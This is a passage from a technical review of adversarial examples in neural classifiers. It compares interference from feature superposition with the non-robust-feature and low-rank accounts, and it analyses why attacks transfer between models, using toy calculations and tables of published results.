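The reason is the direction of the gradient. In these toy problems, the true class also depends on a linear quantity, the gap in evidence between two classes. An adversarial example exists only if the network's score gap changes sign before the true gap does. If both gaps have gradients in the same direction, they reach zero together, so the attacker gains nothing. Overlap turns the network's gradient away from the true one, by 58 degrees for neighbouring classes in the pentagon network. An attacker following the network's gradient therefore changes the true gap only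 about half as fast as a direct attack on the evidence would.

This is the geometry of Tanay and Griffin's tilted boundaries, but here the tilt comes from a shortage of dimensions, not from overfitting.

Interference therefore explains why inputs irrelevant to a decision have nonzero weights, which the weight-sum argument takes for granted. Stevinson and colleagues similarly argue that linearity makes gradient attacks possible, while superposition determines which directions are sensitive. Anyone who knows the weights can calculate every attack without mentioning superposition, as a supporter of the linearity account could point out, but the weights alone don't explain why training failed to find better ones or predict that widening the hidden layer would help. Overlap is also only one source of nonzero weights on irrelevant inputs, since logistic regression acquires them without a hidden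 layer and random networks have them before training.

The interference account depends on linearity. Ninety-nine small activations can move a readout by 18ε only because the layer passes each one on and adds them up. If the network set every activation below some threshold to zero before compressing them, an attack with changes smaller than the threshold would have no effect on previously inactive features.

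### Equal rank, different attacks

Stevinson and colleagues respond to the possibility that the narrow layer matters only because it lowers the rank of the combined matrix (the number of independent directions in which its output can vary). They use two networks that each store three classes in two dimensions. Both use $v_1 = (1, 0)$ and $v_2 = (0, 1)$, and they differ only in the third direction. The table compares the best ℓ2 attack from class 1 to class 2 on each network.

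| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of class 3 | (0.71, 0.71) | (0.71, −0.71) |
| Relative change to inputs 1, 2 and 3 | −1, +1, 0 | −1, +1, −1.41 |
| Length of the gradient | 1.41 | 2 |
| Rank | 2 | 2 |
| Singular values of the encoder | 1.41 and 1 | 1.41 and 1 |

A matrix's singular values are the factors by which it stretches inputs along its principal directions. The two encoders have the same singular values, so they have the same total weight and the same maximum amplification. But the attack on A does not change input 3, while the attack on B changes it more than either of the other inputs.

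For the input (0.6, 0.2, 0), class 1 leads class 2 by 0.4 in both networks. Closing that gap in A takes an ℓ2 change of 0.28, which also ties the true evidence. In B it takes a change of only 0.20, which leaves class 1 ahead by 0.2 in the true evidence. As in the pentagon, the attack on B needs an input to go below zero.

The example shows that rank doesn't determine the attack, but it doesn't show that B is more vulnerable overall, because an arrangement that protects one pair of classes can expose another. In A, direction 3 lies midway between the other two, so class 3 already scores 0.57 on this input against 0.60 for class 1. An attacker who would accept any wrong answer needs a change of only about 0.04 to make A output "class 3". For B, the smallest successful attack is still the one of size 0.20.

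A network can also have low rank without interference. If it stored classes 1 and 2 at right angles and dropped class 3, its rank would still be 2. An attack from class 1 to class 2 would then change only the evidence for those classes. The network would never recognise class 3, but that is an ordinary error that appears on clean inputs.

### Whether overlap only enlarges the gradient

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues estimate that the damage from a small ℓ∞ attack is proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. In the crowded layer, overlap raises this sum from 1 to about 19. This could mean that overlap matters only because it enlarges gradients.

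For a linear network this is partly right, since a change to the input can affect the output only through the gradient. But whether the network has adversarial examples depends on how large the gradient is compared with the score gap, and how far it points away from the true evidence, not on its size alone. A network that stores the five classes at right angles has a gradient of length 1.41 for the gap between any two scores, compared with 1.86 for neighbouring classes in the pentagon. Multiplying all the right-angle network's scores by 1.31 would make the gradients equally long without changing any answers, and the network would still have no adversarial examples.

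The experiments on networks that rebuild their inputs can't separate overlap from gradient size. The formula for features per dimension adds up the squared weights, so it also measures how large the weights are. Elhage and colleagues' attack on each feature follows a row of $W^\top W$, which is the gradient of that feature's output when its ReLU is on. There is still some reason to treat the measure as a count of features, because these networks use the same weights to store and read each feature and their output has to match the input, so the weights can't simply grow. But either explanation would predict the close correlation between features per dimension and vulnerability.

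The dip in vulnerability at antipodal pairs also isn't evidence for one explanation over the other. If it occurs because ReLUs block some of the interference, gradients measured on the actual inputs would be smaller too, because a ReLU that is off has a gradient of zero.

### Low rank and compressible networks

Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025), in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, develop the low-rank explanation in detail. Two of them also worked on the paper by Stevinson and colleagues. Barsbey and colleagues call a layer compressible if a few rows or singular values of its weight matrix dominate the rest, so that an engineer could remove the others with little effect.

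Suppose the squares of a layer's singular values add up to 100. If 100 directions share this total equally, each singular value is 1. If only four directions share it, each is 5, and a perturbation along one of them grows fivefold as it passes through the layer. The total weight is the same in both cases. The general result limits the largest singular value, $\|W\|_2$:

$$\|W\|_2 \le \frac{1 - r}{1 - \beta} \cdot \frac{\sqrt{h}}{k} \, \|W\|_F$$

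Here $\|W\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights, $h$ is the width of the layer, $k$ is the number of dominant singular values, $r$ is the share of the sum of singular values that lies outside those $k$, and $\beta$ measures how unequal the dominant ones are. This upper limit can be loose. In the example with four directions it is 25, while the true value is 5. Barsbey and colleagues accept some looseness in return for terms that are easy to interpret. They varied the rank of small networks and found a correlation of 0.947 between a limit built from this result and the extra loss that attacks caused.

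They tested the idea on MNIST using a network with one hidden layer of 400 units. A penalty on the sum of the singular values made the layer more compressible, and they reset the total weight after every training step so that only its distribution could change. Robust accuracy fell sharply as the penalty increased. The attacks also aligned more closely with the dominant directions and changed the hidden activations by a larger fraction of their original size.

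Barsbey and colleagues also tested the size and concentration of the weights separately, training some networks with increasingly concentrated weights and others with a larger total weight but no pressure to concentrate it. Both changes made ordinary attacks more effective, but only concentration made the networks vulnerable to universal adversarial examples, in which one perturbation works on many different inputs. This would make sense if concentration creates directions that are sensitive whatever the input. So even in the low-rank account, larger gradients don't fully explain adversarial vulnerability.

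*An Information-Theoretic Explanation for the Adversarial Fragility of AI Classifiers* (2019) makes a broader claim about compression. It argues that a classifier is necessarily fragile because it must discard most of the information in its input. This is too strong if fragility means that a small change is enough to cause an error. Tanay and Griffin's classifier for black and white half-images reduced 10,000 pixels to a single score and had no adversarial examples, because it kept the right information. Compression is harmful when it squeezes several relevant inputs into the same few dimensions, but not when it only discards irrelevant ones.

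Stevinson and colleagues regard the low-rank account as compatible with theirs. A narrow layer limits the rank and forces the class directions to overlap, and the arrangement of those directions determines the attack. Their three-class example supports this. Its two encoders have equal singular values, so it also shows that the largest singular value alone can't predict an attack.

The example is a weaker objection to the full theory of Barsbey and colleagues, which also includes how the dominant directions of one layer align with those of the next. In network B, the encoder's most sensitive direction runs along $v_2 - v_1$, the direction that separates classes 1 and 2, while in network A it is at right angles to $v_2 - v_1$. Multiplying the length of $v_2 - v_1$ (1.41) by the singular value along it gives the correct gradient lengths, 1.41 for A and 2 for B. A theory that includes both the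 singular values and the alignment of directions can therefore distinguish the networks.

In a linear network, the two theories describe the same matrix. A list of overlaps shows which features an attack will change, while singular values can be calculated even when nobody knows what the features are. The theories could still differ in networks that have more dimensions than they need. The MNIST network had 400 hidden units for ten classes, so nothing forced the class directions to overlap, yet concentrating the weights made it more vulnerable. The penalty may have pushed those directions into a smaller space and created interference there, but the experiment did not test whether this happened, because it tracked singular directions rather than overlaps between features.

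## Whether interference and non-robust features are the same thing

If interference explains adversarial examples, an attack works by changing inputs that have nothing to do with the decision, whereas if non-robust features explain them, the changed inputs are real evidence that people can't see.

### A faint texture and a crowded readout

Suppose cat fur has a fine texture that dog fur lacks, too faint for people to notice. A network measures the texture and correctly treats it as evidence for "cat". When an attacker adds the texture to a picture of a dog, the picture contains the same evidence as real cat pictures. Any network that relies on the texture can be misled this way, however many dimensions it has. Ignoring the texture prevents this attack but reduces accuracy on ordinary pictures.

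Now suppose that the network recognises cats by their ears, whiskers and body shape. Its direction for "cat" overlaps slightly with its directions for brickwork, gravel, wheel spokes and several hundred other features. The attacker adds a trace of each to an image, and the "cat" readout rises. If a second network were trained on the same photographs but had enough dimensions to store "cat" at right angles to every other feature, its "cat" readout would hardly change.

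A non-robust feature is brittle because of the data and the norm that defines a small change, whereas interference makes a feature brittle because of the way one network stores it. Stevinson and colleagues say that the same feature can be robust if a network encodes it at right angles to the directions that matter for a decision, and brittle if it interferes with them. In the crowded layer with 100 features in 20 dimensions, an attacker who can change every feature by ε needs an ε of only about 0.026 to move a readout by 0.5, compared with 0.5 if the features were at right angles.

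The two kinds of attack should also produce different pictures. The texture occurs in ordinary photographs, whereas an interference attack combines features in ways that natural pictures don't. Stevinson and colleagues therefore expect interference attacks to produce images outside the thin region of image space that real images occupy.

The formal definition of a useful, non-robust feature blurs this distinction. A network's "cat" score is itself a function of the picture, so it meets the definition if it predicts the label and small perturbations usually reverse it, whether or not interference is the cause. If interference is the cause, the score is a mixture of the kind Goh described, with a robust, useful part (the ears and whiskers) and a brittle, useless part (the overlaps). The two accounts make different claims only if "non-robust feature" means, more narrowly, a pattern that predicts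 the label by itself and that a small perturbation can reverse. The rest of this comparison calls that a brittle pattern.

### What relabelled attacks could teach

The relabelling experiment looks like strong evidence against interference. A new network learned the true classes from attacked pictures with the wrong labels, and it is hard to see how it could have learned anything about cats from traces of brickwork and gravel.

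Gorton and Lewis reply that attacks "encode interfering combinations of genuinely useful circuits", where a circuit is a part of a network that does a particular job. They offer this as one line in a table and don't test it. We can use the toy classifier of Stevinson and colleagues to check whether the reply could work. The calculation that follows is an unpublished argument from their formula.

It assumes that the input is $k$ numbers, each giving the evidence for one class, and that the true class has the most evidence. The attacked network stores and reads the classes along the same directions, $v_1$ to $v_k$, which are random unit vectors in $m$ dimensions. The attacker uses the best ℓ2 attack on the gap between a source class $s$ and a target class $t$, and may push inputs below zero. These data contain no brittle patterns. A classifier that compared the $k$ numbers would always be right,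 and no attack could change its answer without changing the true class.

The attack changes input $i$ in proportion to $v_i \cdot (v_t - v_s)$. For the target's own input this is $1 - v_t \cdot v_s$, which is positive whenever the two directions differ. An interference attack therefore always adds some real evidence for the target, and it removes the same amount from the source. Together these two changes contribute about 2 to the squared length of the attack, before scaling to the budget. Each of the other $k-2$ inputs contributes about $2/m$. The share that falls on the source and the target is therefore about

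$$\frac{1}{1 + (k-2)/m}$$

For 90 classes in 30 dimensions, the share is about a quarter. With a budget of 0.2, the attack raises the evidence for the target by about 0.07, lowers the evidence for the source by the same amount, and changes every other input by about 0.02.

Now suppose that someone gives every input a random target, attacks it and labels it with that target. A new learner sees the $k$ numbers directly. It averages all the inputs that carry each label, then scores a new input by its dot product with each average. Because the labels are random, the original inputs average out to the same values under every label. The only difference between the averages is the mean perturbation, which for label $t$ is proportional to $v_i \cdot (v_t - \bar{v})$ at input $i$, where $\bar{v}$ is the mean of all the class directions. This assumes that the attacks all need about the same scaling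 to fit the budget. On a clean input $x$, which the attacked network stores as $h = \sum_i x_i v_i$, the part of the new learner's score that depends on $t$ is proportional to

$$\sum_i x_i \, v_i \cdot (v_t - \bar{v}) = v_t \cdot h - \bar{v} \cdot h$$

The first term is the attacked network's score for class $t$, and the second is the same for every class, so the new learner ranks the classes exactly as the attacked network does. If that network is 95% accurate, so is the new learner, even though it trained only on attacked inputs with random labels. It also inherits the network's adversarial examples, although it has no narrow layer.

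The random-target result doesn't refute interference, because relabelling can succeed even when the data contain no brittle patterns. It can succeed through the leakage that Goh identified, in which an attack nudges a robust feature towards the target.

With fixed targets, every input of class $s$ carries the same wrong label, so its visible evidence no longer averages out. Suppose each input has evidence $a$ for its own class only. After the attack, inputs labelled $t$ have evidence of about $a - 0.36\varepsilon$ for their source class and $0.36\varepsilon$ for $t$. The new learner recognises real members of $t$ only if $0.36\varepsilon > a - 0.36\varepsilon$. But in that case the attack has changed the true class, so it hasn't produced an adversarial example. If the attack leaves the true class unchanged, this learner learns the wrong classes.

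The fixed-target network of Ilyas and colleagues still classified 43.7% of CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly. Interference explains this result much less easily than the better-known random-target one. The result doesn't rule interference out, because a deep network trained on pixels may give faint patterns far more weight than this simple learner does. But that extra weight would also need an explanation, and the obvious candidate is brittle patterns in real photographs.

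The toy model also allows attacks like Nakkiran's, whose perturbations don't help a learner classify clean inputs. An attacker who doesn't change the source and target inputs keeps about 86% of the effect on the score gap, so the budget has to be only about 16% larger to produce the same effect. With random targets, the simple learner would then misclassify almost every clean input, because the perturbations towards a class would contain no evidence for it.

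### Small mixtures in every unit

Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, proposed a cause that fits neither account neatly. In their model, each input is a sparse combination of $d$ features plus noise:

$$x = \sum_j z_j M_j + \text{noise}$$

The $M_j$ are directions in the input, and only about $q$ of the $d$ strengths $z_j$ are nonzero in each example. The label is the sign of $\sum_j u_j z_j$. The weights $u_j$ are all of similar size, so every feature counts toward one class or the other.

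They proved that gradient descent on a two-layer ReLU network produces many hidden units whose weights look roughly like this, up to scaling:

$$w \approx M_j + \Theta\!\left(\frac{q}{d}\right) \sum_{j' \neq j} u_{j'} M_{j'}$$

Here Θ means "of the order of". Each such unit detects one feature almost purely, but also contains a faint mixture of all the others, which Allen-Zhu and Li call a dense mixture. A natural input activates only a few features, so the mixture has little effect on the unit's response. A perturbation that adds a little of every feature has an effect about $\sqrt{d}$ times as large for its length, or about 100 times with 10,000 features, ignoring constants.

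The mixtures arise because each step of gradient descent moves the weights towards whatever correlates with the label on average, and the sum of all the features, weighted by $u_j$, always does. They build up even if training starts from pure units, and neither more data nor regularisation helps. The trained network has near-perfect clean accuracy and near-zero robust accuracy, although there is an accurate and robust network that would satisfy the training objective just as well.

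Each unit responds to its own feature plus small amounts of many others, as it would under interference, but the network doesn't lack space for the features. Allen-Zhu and Li made the feature directions orthogonal, with exactly as many features as dimensions, to show that the mixtures don't come from overlap between features. Their network also has more hidden units than features, so widening it wouldn't remove the mixtures.

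The model also contains a brittle pattern, the weighted sum of all the features. Without noise, a linear classifier that uses only this sum is perfectly accurate, but changes of length about $1/\sqrt{d}$ defeat it. With enough noise, the sum becomes too unreliable to classify inputs by itself, but it still correlates with the label, so gradient descent keeps adding it to every unit. A network that counts a feature only when its strength passes a threshold can withstand larger changes, approaching $1/\sqrt{q}$ in length. With $d = 10{,}000$ features, of which about $q = 28$ are active, that is roughly 0.19 instead of 0.01.

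Adversarial training achieves this in their model by removing the mixtures and leaving the rest of each unit almost unchanged, which they call feature purification. They tested this on CIFAR-10 with AlexNet and a 34-layer network. In the 34-layer network, most units pointed in nearly the same direction after adversarial training as before, while robust accuracy under ℓ2 attacks rose from 0% to more than 42%. Clean accuracy was above 80% before and above 65% after. This supports the claim that small changes to many units can make a large difference to robustness, but it doesn't show that the removed parts were the kind of mixtures described in the theorem.

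*Revisiting the Relationship between Adversarial and Clean Training* (2025) still builds on the same formula, but it describes $q$ as the number of image classes, whereas in the original $q$ is the number of active features.

Elimadi instead argues that adversarial training makes a network drop its non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to store and therefore less superposition. As evidence, Elimadi reports that the features a network dropped had carried more interference, on average, than those it kept. The features it kept tended to be in antipodal pairs, where the ReLU can block much of the interference.

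I don't think this evidence supports the proposed order of events. In Gorton and Lewis's toy setup, all features are equally important and equally common, so nothing in the data makes one more brittle than another. A feature becomes brittle only when the network gives it a crowded position. The finding that networks drop the most crowded features is good evidence for interference, but calling those features "non-robust" in the sense of Ilyas and colleagues assumes the link between interference and non-robustness that still has to be shown. The disagreement with Allen-Zhu and Li may also be smaller than it looks, since their network has room for every feature and doesn't have to drop any.

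### Brittle parts of visible patterns

The contrast between a faint texture and visible ears and whiskers may be too sharp. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) suggest in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* that many non-robust features respond to small parts of things people recognise. For example, a robust feature might detect the shape of a whole dog, while a non-robust one detects the texture of its nose. That texture is easy to alter and looks meaningless by itself, but it is part of the same visible object. They call such features entangled, and distinguish them from features that respond to quirks of the dataset unrelated to anything a person would see.

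To test whether robust and non-robust features are entangled, they trained networks on relabelled adversarial examples, in which only non-robust features should help predict the label. They then tested these networks on images reconstructed with an adversarially trained network, in which only that network's robust features should predict the label. If robust and non-robust features responded to unrelated patterns, test accuracy should be no better than chance. The table gives the results, where ε is the ℓ2 budget used to train the robust network.

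| Test pictures | CIFAR-10, random targets | CIFAR-10, fixed targets | ImageNet-9, random targets | ImageNet-9, fixed targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 46.8% | 21.9% | 49.2% | 38.3% |
| Rebuilt, ε = 1/4 | 22.1% | 12.8% | 24.6% | 21.8% |
| Rebuilt, ε = 1/2 | 23.4% | 14.3% | 28.6% | 24.4% |
| Rebuilt, ε = 1 | 21.4% | 13.2% | 31.4% | 23.7% |

Guessing scores 10% on CIFAR-10. The random-target networks scored about twice that, but leakage of robust features could explain some or all of the difference. With fixed targets, leakage should have lowered the score below 10%, so even a small excess is informative. But the excess is only 3 or 4 points, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

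The ImageNet-9 scores look better when compared with the 11.1% that Springer and colleagues give for guessing. Their nine classes are the same animal groups as in Restricted ImageNet, where dogs make up more than half of the original categories. If their test set is just as uneven, a network could beat 11.1% by favouring the largest group.

Entanglement and interference both connect brittle features to robust ones, but entanglement does so in the training data and interference in the network's representation. A dog and its nose appear together in photographs, so every network trained on those photographs encounters them together. Overlapping directions, however, can connect a dog to brickwork in one network and to something else in another. An attack towards "dog" should therefore contain doglike details if entanglement is the main cause, and a much more varied mix of details if interference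 is.

The experiment doesn't separate these possibilities, because interference attacks also add some robust evidence for their target. The random-target results are what we would expect from the toy calculation. The fixed-target excess is small, but it fits entanglement better.

Springer and colleagues also use "feature" in a way that brings the accounts closer. They call a unit in the network's last hidden layer a feature, and what that unit responds to in the picture a pattern. A unit can be non-robust because its pattern is faint or because other patterns also affect the unit. The statistical test of robustness gives the same result in both cases.

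### Bugs made of features

Much of the debate is about whether adversarial examples are "bugs", meaning accidental faults in a network, or "features", meaning real patterns in the data. Interference doesn't fit neatly into either category. Each stored feature may be useful, and shared storage may help the network more than it hurts, but the false signal that an attacker exploits doesn't reflect a real pattern in the data.

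Someone who favours non-robust features can argue that the toy experiments don't separate the effect of overlap between features from the effect of storing more of them. A network that stores more features gives an attacker more to exploit, so vulnerability would rise with superposition even if overlap did no harm. This is a fair objection for networks that reconstruct their inputs, because their hidden layer has a fixed size, so storing more features always means more crowding.

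The toy classifiers provide better evidence on whether interference and non-robust features are the same thing. Stevinson and colleagues found that networks with four classes in two dimensions were easier to attack than networks with five classes in five dimensions, even though the four-class networks gave the attacker fewer classes to exploit.

A related complaint is that the features-per-dimension measure also depends on the size of the weights. This matters most when applying the measure to ordinary classifiers. Doubling all the weights of a ReLU classifier without biases quadruples the measure but doesn't change any of its predicted classes.

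People disagree about what the interference account predicts when deep, narrow networks are compared with shallow, wide ones of the same total size. Narrow layers might have more superposition, because each has to pass on all the information about the image that later layers use, with fewer units. But if both networks learn the same features and have the same number of units, the total amount of superposition could be similar. Until someone measures the overlaps between features in both kinds of network, a difference in robustness in either direction would be weak evidence about superposition.

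### Ways to reconcile the accounts

Elimadi argues, roughly, that interference is the mechanism by which networks come to misread brittle patterns. On this view, Ilyas and colleagues explained what networks rely on but not how they represent it, and superposition fills the gap. Taken strictly, this implies that a network without superposition would be safe even if the data were full of brittle patterns. The Gaussian model of Ilyas and colleagues is a counterexample, because its classifier has no hidden layer, yet an attacker can fool it by moving inputs along a predictive direction of low variance. A weaker version, in which overlap makes brittle patterns easier to attack, is still possible.

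Another proposal is that the accounts describe two separate causes. Stevinson and colleagues say that their explanation complements the others. On this view, removing one cause should leave some vulnerability, and the share due to each could vary between networks. These shares would be hard to measure because an attacker can exploit both causes at once. Suppose that each cause contributes a component of length 1 to the gradient of a linear score, and that the two components are at right angles. Removing one shortens the gradient from 1.41 to 1, so an ℓ2 attacker needs a perturbation only 41% larger to have the same effect. An experiment that eliminated superposition might then produce a modest gain in robustness, and people could easily conclude that superposition was a minor cause even though it contributed as much as the other.

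The two sides may also be saying the same thing in different words. This is true if "non-robust feature" has its broad formal meaning, because every score that interference makes vulnerable then counts as one. But accepting that meaning requires giving up the claim that brittleness comes from the data, because the $k$ numbers in the toy problem have no brittle patterns and only the network's choice of directions creates the vulnerable score. Treating the two explanations as the same also hides a practical difference, since a wider layer could help against interference but would do nothing about a faint texture that really does predict "cat".

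I find the second proposal the most convincing. The toy classifiers are vulnerable without brittle patterns, and the Gaussian classifier is vulnerable without superposition, so each cause can work alone. In Allen-Zhu and Li's model, however, a brittle pattern in the data produces something that looks like interference in a network with spare capacity. Finding many small overlaps in a trained network is therefore not enough to show that a lack of capacity caused them.

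## Why attacks transfer between models

An attack designed for one model can fool another only if both respond to some of the same changes. Near-linearity alone doesn't make them do so. Two random networks with independent weights may both be easy to attack, but their gradients for a CIFAR-10 picture are almost at right angles, with a typical cosine of about 0.018. An attack on one is therefore no better than noise against the other.

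For two nearly linear models, the cosine $c$ between their gradients determines how well an ℓ2 attack transfers. An attack built on the first model moves the second model's score $c$ times as far as a direct attack of the same length. To have the same effect as the direct attack, the transferred perturbation must be $1/c$ times as long, or five times as long when $c = 0.2$. The cosine is the same in both directions, so if attacks transfer better in one direction than the other, the difference must come from how easy each model is to fool.

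In all three accounts, training data make models alike, but the accounts differ on whether the similarity lies in the weights, the brittle patterns that networks rely on, or the way networks pack their features.

### Similar weights

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that transfer is common because any large enough change to an input will work if it points even partly along a model's gradient. To explain why different models often give the same wrong answer, they proposed that every network trained on a task resembles the linear classifier for that task. That classifier's weights hardly depend on which examples it is trained on.

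They tested this by attacking a deep maxout network on MNIST and showing the digits it got wrong to two simpler models.

| Second model | Gives the maxout network's wrong answer | Gives it when both models are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax regression (linear) | 54.6% | 84.6% |
| RBF network | 16.0% | 54.3% |

These figures imply that softmax regression misclassified about 65% of the digits and the RBF network about 29%. If two models chose at random among the nine wrong digits, they would agree 11% of the time. Softmax regression, which is linear, agreed with the maxout network far more often than the RBF network did, as the hypothesis predicts.

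But the RBF network is far from linear, and it still agreed more than half the time. Goodfellow and colleagues infer that its behaviour has a strong linear component. They claim only that linear behaviour is a major cause of shared mistakes. The agreement could also arise because some digits look alike, so any model that misreads a 4 is likely to answer 9. Klause and Bunzel (2025), in *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, note that Liu and colleagues found in 2017 that the linear explanation of transfer did not hold for networks trained on ImageNet.

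### Shared brittle patterns

Ilyas and colleagues attribute transfer to brittle patterns in the data. If they are right, networks trained on separate samples of the data should learn many of the same patterns, and an attack that alters one will affect every network that relies on it.

They tested this with fixed-target relabelled pictures made by attacking a ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier. They trained five architectures on these pictures and measured their accuracy on ordinary photographs. They also measured how often attacks on the ResNet-50 fooled ordinarily trained networks of each architecture. The architectures that learned more from the relabelled pictures were also fooled more often by transferred attacks.

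This result links two facts that had seemed unrelated, but it covers only five architectures, and the other accounts predict the same relationship because an architecture that resembles the ResNet-50 in any relevant way should both learn more from its attacks and be more vulnerable to them. In the toy calculation with relabelled attacks, the new learner copied the attacked network's overlaps even though the data contained no brittle patterns. Nakkiran's attacks did not transfer, and a new network did not learn the true classes from them, which fits both accounts for the same reason.

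### Similar packing

On the interference account, attacks transfer when networks arrange their features in similar ways. Stevinson and colleagues tested this in their toy classifier by changing which inputs tend to be active together. They used three kinds of training data:

- In uncorrelated data, each input is active independently of the others.
- In paired data, each input of one class has a partner in another class, and the two become active together.
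- In globally correlated data, the classes form a circle. Each example has a random position on the circle, and classes near that position are more likely to be active.

For each kind of data, ten networks were trained from different random starting weights, and all 45 pairs were compared. The measure of how similarly two networks packed their classes was the correlation between their lists of cosines, with one cosine for every pair of class directions. A network and a rotated copy of it would score 1.

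| Training data | Attacks that transfer | Similarity, 6 classes in 2 dimensions | Similarity, 90 classes in 30 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrelated | 5% | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Paired | 33% | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| Global | 98% | 0.92 | 0.80 |

The 2026 replication also found that similarity and transfer rise together as the correlations get stronger. Its figures for paired and global data differed from the originals, a difference the replicators attribute to their choice of parameters.

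The effect is very large, but the correlations change the data as well as the packing. When neighbouring classes are active together, the top two classes may have nearly equal evidence, which makes the prediction easy to flip in any network. Global correlation also makes neighbouring classes weak predictors of the label. If classes 1 and 3 are active, class 2 is more likely than a class on the far side of the circle. The networks may therefore share attacks because they learned the same predictive patterns, as the non-robust-feature account would predict. Comparing pairs of networks trained on the same kind of data would avoid both problems. Transfer rates between networks trained on paired data had a standard deviation of 18 percentage points, and the interference account predicts that the most similarly packed pairs had the highest rates.

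### Rotated and stretched copies

Stevinson and colleagues also prove that two networks share their best attacks if one is a rotated copy of the other. Let $Q$ be a rotation or reflection, so that $Q^\top Q = I$. Suppose that the second network's encoder is $QW_e$ and its class directions are $Qw_c$. The direction of its best attack from class $j$ to class $k$ is then

$$(QW_e)^\top (Qw_k - Qw_j) = W_e^\top Q^\top Q\,(w_k - w_j) = W_e^\top (w_k - w_j)$$

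which is the same as for the first network.

The proof is correct, but the same cancellation applies to the scores, so the two networks give identical outputs for every input. Any attack on one would work on the other, whether or not superposition is involved.

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer et al., 2025) uses a more general version of this argument, in which $Q$ can be any invertible matrix and the readout is adjusted to compensate. Networks can therefore share every attack without having the same packing. For example, suppose we stretch the pentagon network's activations threefold along one axis and shrink its readout directions threefold along the same axis. The angle between the stored directions of classes 1 and 2 grows from 72 to 84 degrees, and the angle between their readout directions shrinks to 46, but the outputs don't change. The networks have to share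 the overlap between each stored direction and each readout direction. In a linear network, those overlaps are the entries of the combined weight matrix, so similar packing explains transfer by explaining why the weights are similar.

Gupta and colleagues also studied attacks that change a hidden layer's activations instead of the picture. If a second network's activations are a randomly rotated copy of the first's, the change that most damages the first network is as likely to help the second as to harm it. On average, it affects the second only about $\sqrt{2/(\pi H)}$ times as strongly as the first, where $H$ is the number of dimensions. With 512 dimensions, that is about 3.5%.

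One experiment tested transfer between ten ResNet-18 networks that differed only in their random starting weights. Adversarial changes to images worked about as well, or slightly less well, on networks that weren't used to design them. Changes to hidden activations mostly failed to transfer, with occasional exceptions at the first layer. The ℓ∞ budgets for the images were larger than the usual 8/255, which favours transfer. The results suggest that these networks compute similar functions using differently oriented activations. This is compatible with the interference explanation, because rotating the activations preserves the overlaps between features, but successful transfer alone is not evidence that two networks pack their features in a similar way.

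### When correlated features tilt together

Stevinson and colleagues think that correlations control packing because features that are often active together move apart, which reduces interference between them. The replicators found that this depends on how much room the network has. They gradually raised the probability that a class's partner would be active at the same time. Partners stayed close to right angles when the network had room to spare, but when space was short they turned towards each other until each pair shared roughly one direction.

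Elhage and colleagues had described a similar pattern in their compressing networks. Correlated features were at right angles when there was enough space, close together when there was less, and merged when there was least.

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, explain why it can help a network to place feature directions close together. Their team includes all four researchers from the transfer experiment. They trained networks to compress lists showing which of 10,000 common words appeared in passages from Wikipedia. If the directions for "December" and "Christmas" overlap, the presence of "December" adds to the readout of "Christmas". This addition is usually correct because the two words often appear together. In networks with only 200 dimensions, the directions for words with related meanings formed clusters. The clusters weakened at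 800 dimensions but returned when the training penalised large weights.

The penalty matters because keeping features apart greatly increases the sum of the squared weights. When a network relies on a ReLU to filter out interference, each stored word needs a direction of length about 1, so this sum is about 10,000. A linear network that uses the correlations instead needs a sum of only 200, one for each dimension.

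Both mechanisms predict transfer because the data would determine how features are arranged, but they imply different attacks. If correlated features move apart, an attack on "Christmas" has to use words that seldom occur with it. If they tilt toward each other, the attacker can add a little "December", which is real evidence for "Christmas". This second mechanism is much closer to the non-robust-feature account. It would also mean that overlaps that reflect real correlations are the most likely to transfer, while accidental overlaps differ from one network to the next.

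### The same patterns in different arrangements

The accounts disagree most clearly about two networks that rely on the same patterns but represent them with different overlaps. An attack that alters a shared pattern, such as the texture of cat fur, should work on both networks, but one that relies on the overlaps in one network should be much less effective on the other.

The toy calculation for 90 classes with random directions in 30 dimensions shows how much of its effect an attack would lose when transferred to another model. The table gives the average effect of an ℓ2 attack of length 1 on the score gap between two classes and on the true gap in evidence. The crowded networks have 30 dimensions, while the uncrowded network has 90 and stores its classes at right angles.

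| Attack made on | Used on | Change in the score gap | Change in the true gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowded network | The same network | 2.8 | 0.7 |
| Crowded network | Another crowded network, packed differently | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Crowded network | Uncrowded network | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Uncrowded network | Crowded network | 1.4 | 1.4 |

The attack changes the score gap four times as fast as the true gap on the network it was made for. It changes both at the same rate on a network with different packing, because the two networks respond in the same way only to the real evidence in the attack. The attack can then fool the second network without changing the true class only if that network already underestimates the gap. This fits the 5% transfer rate for uncorrelated data.

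A similar comparison may be possible with photographs. Stevinson and colleagues took a vision transformer (a network that processes a picture as a sequence of patches) pretrained on more than 14 million images. They added a narrow layer and fine-tuned the network on CIFAR-10 several times. The class directions were about equally spaced, but in a different order each time. Networks trained only on CIFAR-10 arranged their classes much more consistently.

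The fine-tuned networks all start from the same weights, so they probably rely on many of the same patterns. If attacks transferred poorly between them, that would be strong evidence for interference at the narrow layer. Good transfer would be harder to interpret because the networks may also pack features in the same way in their earlier layers.

### Networks of different width and training

The last row of the toy table suggests that attacks made on an uncrowded network should transfer better than attacks made on a crowded one. This fits Szegedy and colleagues' finding that attacks on their larger network worked better on the smaller one than the reverse. But a wider network may not be less crowded, since it may also learn more features. Under the non-robust-feature account, width should matter only if it changes which patterns a network learns.

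In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) provide data on both width and training. They attacked small versions of four architectures and tested the resulting images on eight larger networks, using 2,000 ImageNet photographs and an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255. Each architecture had an ordinary version and an adversarially trained one. Their attack averages gradients along a path from a black image to the photograph, which helps it transfer between different designs. The table gives the larger networks' average accuracy under attack, so lower numbers mean better transfer.

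| Attack made on | Accuracy of ordinary networks | Accuracy of adversarially trained networks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary networks | 32.88% | 48.09% |
| Adversarially trained networks | 26.58% | 13.16% |

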